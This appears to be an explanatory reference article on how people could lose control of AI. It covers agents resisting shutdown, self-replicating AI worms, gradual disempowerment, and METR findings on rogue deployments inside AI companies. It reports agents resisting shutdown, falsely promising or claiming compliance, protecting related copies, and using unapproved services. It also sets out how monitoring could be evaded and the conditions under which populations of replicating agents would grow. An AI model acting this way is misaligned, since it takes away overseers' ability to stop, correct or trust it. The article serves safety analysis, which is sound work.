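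Another way to look for a survival goal is to swap the model's role. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark in which a model judges a software upgrade, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. If the model calls the drawbacks of switching serious in the first role but trivial in the second, it is biased towards whichever system it is playing. The most direct way to test whether a model is imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with such stories in its training data and one without, and compare them.

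### What matters to someone trying to stop it

While an agent can still be stopped, the best response to its resistance depends partly on why it resists. If it is protecting its task, its owner can arrange for someone else to finish the work, or tell it that shutdown takes priority. If it is protecting itself, it may resist less if its owner suspends it and keeps its files instead of deleting it. If it is imitating stories, its developer can change the training, but that won't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

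Once copies are running on other people's machines, why they resist shutdown matters much less than whether shutdown requires the copies' cooperation. In *SurvAIval*, when the agent had to carry out the shutdown itself, resistance succeeded in 82 percent of the cases where it occurred. Most of these agents agreed to shut down and then put it off. When the shutdown would happen unless the agent interfered, agents resisted slightly more often, but succeeded in fewer than half of those cases. A hosting company is therefore more likely to stop an agent by deleting its server than by asking it to shut down.

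Defenders also should not rely on an agent's word that it will comply or has complied. In 35 percent of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to comply and never did, and in another 9 percent it claimed that it already had. Sending one copy to remove the others would also be unwise. When agents resisted a request to shut down a related agent, such as another instance of the same model, they took direct action to prevent the shutdown in 70 percent of cases.

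With enough copies, even rare resistance becomes a practical problem. Suppose 0.3 percent of copies ignore an order to shut down. A thousand test runs in which every copy shut down would not rule out a rate that low, yet an order sent to 10,000 copies would leave about 30 running.

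## The argument that loss of control requires an agent

People often picture loss of control as a machine that refuses to be switched off. If that picture is right, copying alone can't put software beyond control, because somebody can always clean up copies that don't fight back. The argument has three premises:

1. People have lost control of a system only if they cannot regain it.
2. People can regain control of any system that does not work against them.
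3. Working against people successfully takes goals and intelligence.

Therefore, people can lose control only of a system that has goals and intelligence.

If the premises are true, a system that people can't regain control of must be working against them and succeeding, or they would have regained control already. A worm would then become a control problem only once it is an agent.

### The best case for the argument

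Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the non-agentic Scientist AI, give the most careful version of this argument. They divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

The danger seems to shrink if any one of these properties is missing. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances because they can't move. A model trained only to predict text has no preference about what happens in the world. A self-driving system pursues a goal but knows little about anything except roads. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control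 risk". Scientist AI restricts two of them in case one restriction fails.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a similar account in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He worried about systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering and persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And they are strategically aware, meaning that they model fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people.

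Carlsmith then argues that such systems will become feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He expects systems that never seek power in unintended ways to be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the systems people use will therefore seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, and eventually they may permanently disempower nearly everyone. Strategic awareness matters because a system that doesn't know people can interfere with it has no reason to stop them.

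Neither account quite supports the conclusion that loss of control requires goals and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues write only of "most categories", and the dangers they describe come mainly from AI that tries to preserve itself. Carlsmith describes one route to catastrophe without arguing that it is the only one. He also warns that vagueness about ideas such as agentic planning is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

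### Two meanings of "can"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "can", which may refer to what people could do if they all cooperated or to what some actual person or organisation could bring about. People could regain control of Conficker only in the first sense. Every owner of an infected computer could have cleaned it, and if they had all done so in the same week, the worm would have been gone. But nobody had a way to make millions of strangers act, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

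The argument works only if "can" means the same thing throughout. If it means "could if everyone cooperated", the second premise, that people can regain control of any worm that doesn't resist, is probably true. But the first premise, that people have lost control only if they cannot regain it, is then false, because a defender who needs perfect cooperation from millions of strangers has already lost control in any ordinary sense. If "can" means what people are able to organise with the time and authority they have, the first premise is reasonable, but Conficker's abandoned copies are a counterexample to the second.

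The same problem arises when regaining control is possible but extremely costly, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts as a loss of control. A government that could remove a worm only by switching off most of the country's data centres can regain control, but it may reasonably decide not to.

### Regaining control of software that doesn't resist

Something may be hard to switch off even if it doesn't resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the idea that people can simply turn off dangerous AI: that they can notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard.

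Each assumption can fail even when the software does nothing to defend itself. Slammer spread before anyone could respond. No command can reach a copy of PlugX on an unplugged drive. And if Slammer had used the same channel as web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI that is confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. It would be much harder if the AI had spread across personal computers, and finding out which machines it was running on could be "effectively impossible".

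An organisation may also not know that it has anything to shut down. Reid and colleagues describe a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has retired but that are still running, and whose actions people can still trace to the organisation. Suppose BobClaw's copy made a third copy on another provider's server and recorded this only in its own notes. Alice deletes the two servers she knows about and thinks she has finished. The third copy isn't hiding from her and would stop if she asked, but she doesn't know it exists.

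### Handing control over gradually

The best counterexamples to the second premise involve no escape. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes machine learning making people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which may not be what they want. He rejects the usual image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

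For example, a city might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might do so by making crimes harder to report because that is easiest. Reported crime would fall while the streets got more dangerous. If AI shaped enough of the figures that officials watch, they would lose the information they need to notice the problem, even though no system had resisted them.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues call a related process gradual disempowerment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes it as people depending on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control over infrastructure, or can't agree to switch the systems off. This could happen even with AI that would shut down immediately when told to. If an AI system had balanced a country's electricity supply for thirty years and the engineers who knew how to do this had retired, anyone in the control room could turn the system off,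 but the country would lose power.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared a later stage of delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together are far more powerful than humanity. Eventually, he said, people couldn't reverse the change, because almost no one acting in the world, human or AI, would want them to.

This last case fits the argument, since the AI does oppose people in the end. The power supply is harder for a defender of the argument to explain, because the system has no goal that conflicts with anyone's. But the system does need some competence, since people wouldn't hand an electricity grid to a program like Slammer. Gradual handover therefore shows that people can lose control without an opponent, but not that they can lose it this way to a system with no intelligence.

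Self-replicating software could cause the same kind of dependence. If thousands of small businesses came to rely on copies of BobClaw for their bookkeeping, they would oppose a government's attempt to remove the copies, even if the copies did nothing to resist.

### Processes that no single system directs

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause. The process in each story keeps going whoever carries it out. His definition of RAAPs covers processes "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", such as wars and economies.

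In one story, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need anything from outside companies. Competition drives them all to produce more. If one company slows down to protect people, its customers go to a rival, and total production barely changes. Switching off or correcting any single company would therefore achieve little.

A defender can reply that companies and armies consist of agents, so this is hardly a loss of control without agents. That is true, but it reduces the conclusion to the much weaker claim that loss of control requires agents to be involved somewhere, as they are in almost everything that happens in an economy. None of these agents has to aim at the outcome or try to escape anyone's control.

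Self-replicating software can spread without its individual copies being agents. The copies of the Slammer worm were too simple to be agents on most definitions, yet they caused an outbreak. Which copy infected which machine made no difference to the outbreak, and neither did removing any one copy.

### Working against people without a goal of one's own

Selection poses a difficulty for the third premise, that working against people successfully takes goals and intelligence, because it can make software better at this without any copy wanting it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that once AI can replicate and adapt, copies that are better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference will replace the others.

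Whether such a population "works against" people depends on what the phrase means. If it means only that the population's behaviour defeats people's efforts, the third premise is false, because selection can produce that behaviour without goals. If it means that the population is trying to defeat those efforts, the third premise is plausible but the second is false, because people may be unable to remove a resistant population that isn't trying to do anything.

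Christiano describes something between selection and planning in the second half of *What failure looks like*. Training can favour "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These patterns might be quite intelligent, but they would exist because they spread, not because anyone chose them.

An AI worm clearly has some intelligence, but its goal may come from one sentence in a prompt. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an early attempt at this, was instructed to cause harm and achieved nothing, but a more sophisticated agent told to "survive and spread" might do much more.

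This doesn't refute the third premise, because Bengio and colleagues count goals supplied from outside, which means an AI worm has all three pillars. But it does change what the premise implies for safety. Even if developers trained a model that never forms goals of its own, anyone with its weights could still supply one in a few words.

The difference affects how soon the danger could arrive. Air and colleagues note that an advanced model acting on its own initiative would have to copy its weights out of the company or recreate them, and might need specialised hardware. It would also need a lasting motive, which current systems may lack. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to get past the company's security or wait for the model to develop a motive.

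### Containment and adaptation

Defenders of the argument could accept these counterexamples and still say that catastrophe requires an opponent that adapts. People have contained worms in practice. Slammer was a problem for a day, and Conficker infections fell by more than a third a year after they peaked. Software that never changes also gets easier to contain over time, because every patch and every replaced computer leaves it with fewer places to run.

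*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, bases its advice on a similar distinction. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system adapts to whatever responders do, so they need a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. They must also eliminate the system before lifting those measures, because it may have left dormant copies on other devices. In an accidental loss of control, breaking the connections between the systems involved stops the trouble, so automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, may be enough.

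A worm such as PlugX doesn't fit well into either accidental or deliberate loss of control. It has no intentions, so losing control of it is accidental, but an infected USB drive forgotten in a drawer can start a new outbreak just as a dormant copy left on purpose could.

Gruetzemacher treats catastrophe as possible without an adversary. His plans for accidental incidents cover three levels of severity, and the plan for the highest level calls for shutdowns across several countries.

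The defenders' reply still holds if they narrow the conclusion. A severe loss of control can last while people are actively trying to end it only if the software has a steady supply of new ways around their defences. These can come from the software's own intelligence, from selection, or from a human author who keeps writing new versions, as Conficker's did for a few months. Software that people can't remove without unacceptable harm is an exception, because it doesn't have to get around any defences.

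### What a dangerous scale would take

Most of the dangerous scenarios involve many copies. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered AI that could make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to obtain more computing power. With years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies", such a system could improve its harness, retrain itself and perhaps train more advanced successors. METR was concerned that nobody could then put a firm limit on the harm.

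Earning the money may be the hardest part. Suppose each copy earns $3 an hour and runs on a machine that rents for $2 an hour, and the copies spend each month's earnings on machines for the next month. The population would grow by half every month, so one copy would become a million in just under three years. But a million copies would pay about $17.5 billion a year in rent, which is difficult to earn without attracting attention. If each copy earned $1.90 an hour instead, the population would shrink.

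Honest competitors would also push earnings down, because a business can run the same models openly, spend nothing on hiding, and offer the same services for less. An AI worm avoids paying rent for computers by taking over other people's machines, but it has to capture new ones faster than their owners recover them.

Cooperation between copies could change that calculation. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled a population of AI agents that break into computers to start more agents. If each works alone, the population grows only when

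κ × q > μ

where q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds and μ is the share of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. In other words, the reproduction number has to be above one, however many agents there are.

In their second version, all N agents work on one attempt and share what they find. Every agent can use the way in once they have found it, so a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. More agents can search through more possible attacks, which raises the chance of success. In simplified form, that chance is

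p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × N^(−s)

where p₁ is the chance for one agent and s measures how much extra agents help. As an invented example, let p₁ be 5 percent, s be 0.1, κ be 0.5 and μ be 0.2. The population then grows only if the chance of success is above 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent.

| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Shrinks by 18% |
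| 10 | 25% | Shrinks by 8% |
| 100 | 40% | Roughly stable |
| 1,000 | 52% | Grows by 6% |

The agents are equally capable in every row, but a group of ten dies out while a group of a thousand grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. A safety test with ten agents would wrongly suggest that the software can't sustain itself. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and re-estimating the critical number for each new generation of models.

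They call this a toy theory, and some of its assumptions favour growth. In the theory, there is no shortage of computers to capture, and large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. Cooperation is realistic, though. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had set up a message board on OpenAI's internal systems to share weaknesses they had found and coordinate their attacks.

The individual agents don't change when the group passes the critical number, so testing one agent's intelligence wouldn't reveal the danger. This complicates the claim that goals and intelligence are what matter. But the effect depends on agents that can use each other's discoveries, which copies of the Slammer worm couldn't do.

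The Rogue Replication Timeline, a speculative offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027*, imagined about 100,000 rogue AI systems by November 2026 and a million by April 2027. It projected that limits on computing power would stop the number at a few million. November 2026 has passed without any known population of that size. Most of the imagined systems were earning money, usually for whoever had released them. They counted as rogue because nobody could control them, even though many were still following instructions.

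There are good reasons to treat escaped copies as a lower priority than other threats. They would have to spend much of their effort avoiding removal and would have far less computing power than AI companies, so they would probably fall behind newer models. Companies also deliberately run huge numbers of agents and give many of them access to sensitive work, and an agent with that access doesn't need to escape to do serious harm. These are good reasons to doubt that escaped copies would take over the world, but weaker reasons to doubt that they would persist, since old worms persisted without keeping up with newer software.

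### Rogue agents inside AI companies

METR has since investigated whether agents could escape oversight without leaving the company that built them. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly have set up a very small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that nobody at the company knew about or had approved) and may have had a reason to do so. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

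The agents were probably trying to finish a task. Wiblin (2026), commenting on METR's findings, explains that training rewards models for appearing to succeed, and that they often run out of computing credit before they finish. One model was told to use a particular AI service, but the account had no credit left, so it found and used a free alternative online. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

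A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. According to Wiblin, the researcher found that a rogue agent might get enough unwatched computing power to run about one copy of an advanced model. Copying the model's weights would be harder, because at Anthropic and OpenAI two people have to approve access to them. He expected the company to catch a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most, because it would need many actions to achieve anything. For example, if each action had an independent 2 percent chance of being noticed, an agent that took a hundred actions would have an 87 percent chance of being caught.

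The agents were much worse at strategy than at programming. When the researcher asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell 16 effective plans for getting around the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, they did little better than chance. The agents also seem to have been poor at earning money. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000 and four days to make as much as it could, made nothing in any of four runs.

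These findings support the premise that working against people successfully takes intelligence, at least inside a company that is looking for the agent. They also show that skill at software isn't enough. In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks, when GPT-5 could manage tasks of about two hours. By mid-2026, METR was reporting that agents completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they still couldn't keep a rogue deployment going.

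But an AI company is an unusually hard place to hide, because it owns the machines and keeps records of what runs on them and who pays. Nobody has such records for the whole internet, where a worm can survive by making many copies of itself, even if people quickly find most of them.

METR also found that agents are strongest at tasks where they can easily check their progress, such as finding security flaws, and weakest at stealth and judgement. A worm can detect almost at once whether an attack has worked, but an agent trying to hide may get no feedback until somebody catches it. The agents METR studied were therefore better suited to spreading noisily than to hiding. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and companies have released stronger models since, so its findings are not a reliable guide to the latest agents' limits.

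Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences to detect rogue agents, stop them and cut off their resources. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Which properties each kind of loss needs

The table is this reference's own analysis of which properties software needs for each outcome. A nuisance does little harm, however long it lasts. Bounded and strict loss of control are both severe, but only strict loss persists. The last column covers passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions. Adaptation means that the software's methods change when defenders change theirs, whether one copy works out the change or selection produces it.

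| Property | Nuisance | Bounded loss | Strict loss | Passive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Enough by itself | Not needed, but one way to cause it | Not needed if the system can survive a partial shutdown in some other way | Not needed |
| Adaptation | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless people can't afford to remove the system | Not needed |
| Goals | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if selection or human authors supply the adaptation | Not needed |
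| Intelligence | Not needed | Not needed | Probably needed, in the software or in people who keep updating it | Some needed, because people hand decisions to systems that seem competent |

The entries for bounded loss rely on worms such as NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage with fixed code. The entries for strict loss are less certain because no software has yet caused one. The most doubtful entry is whether selection could replace intelligence. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without intelligence, but they exist in enormous numbers. A population of agent files would be far smaller, and it would have to keep finding working attacks while people deliberately changed their defences.
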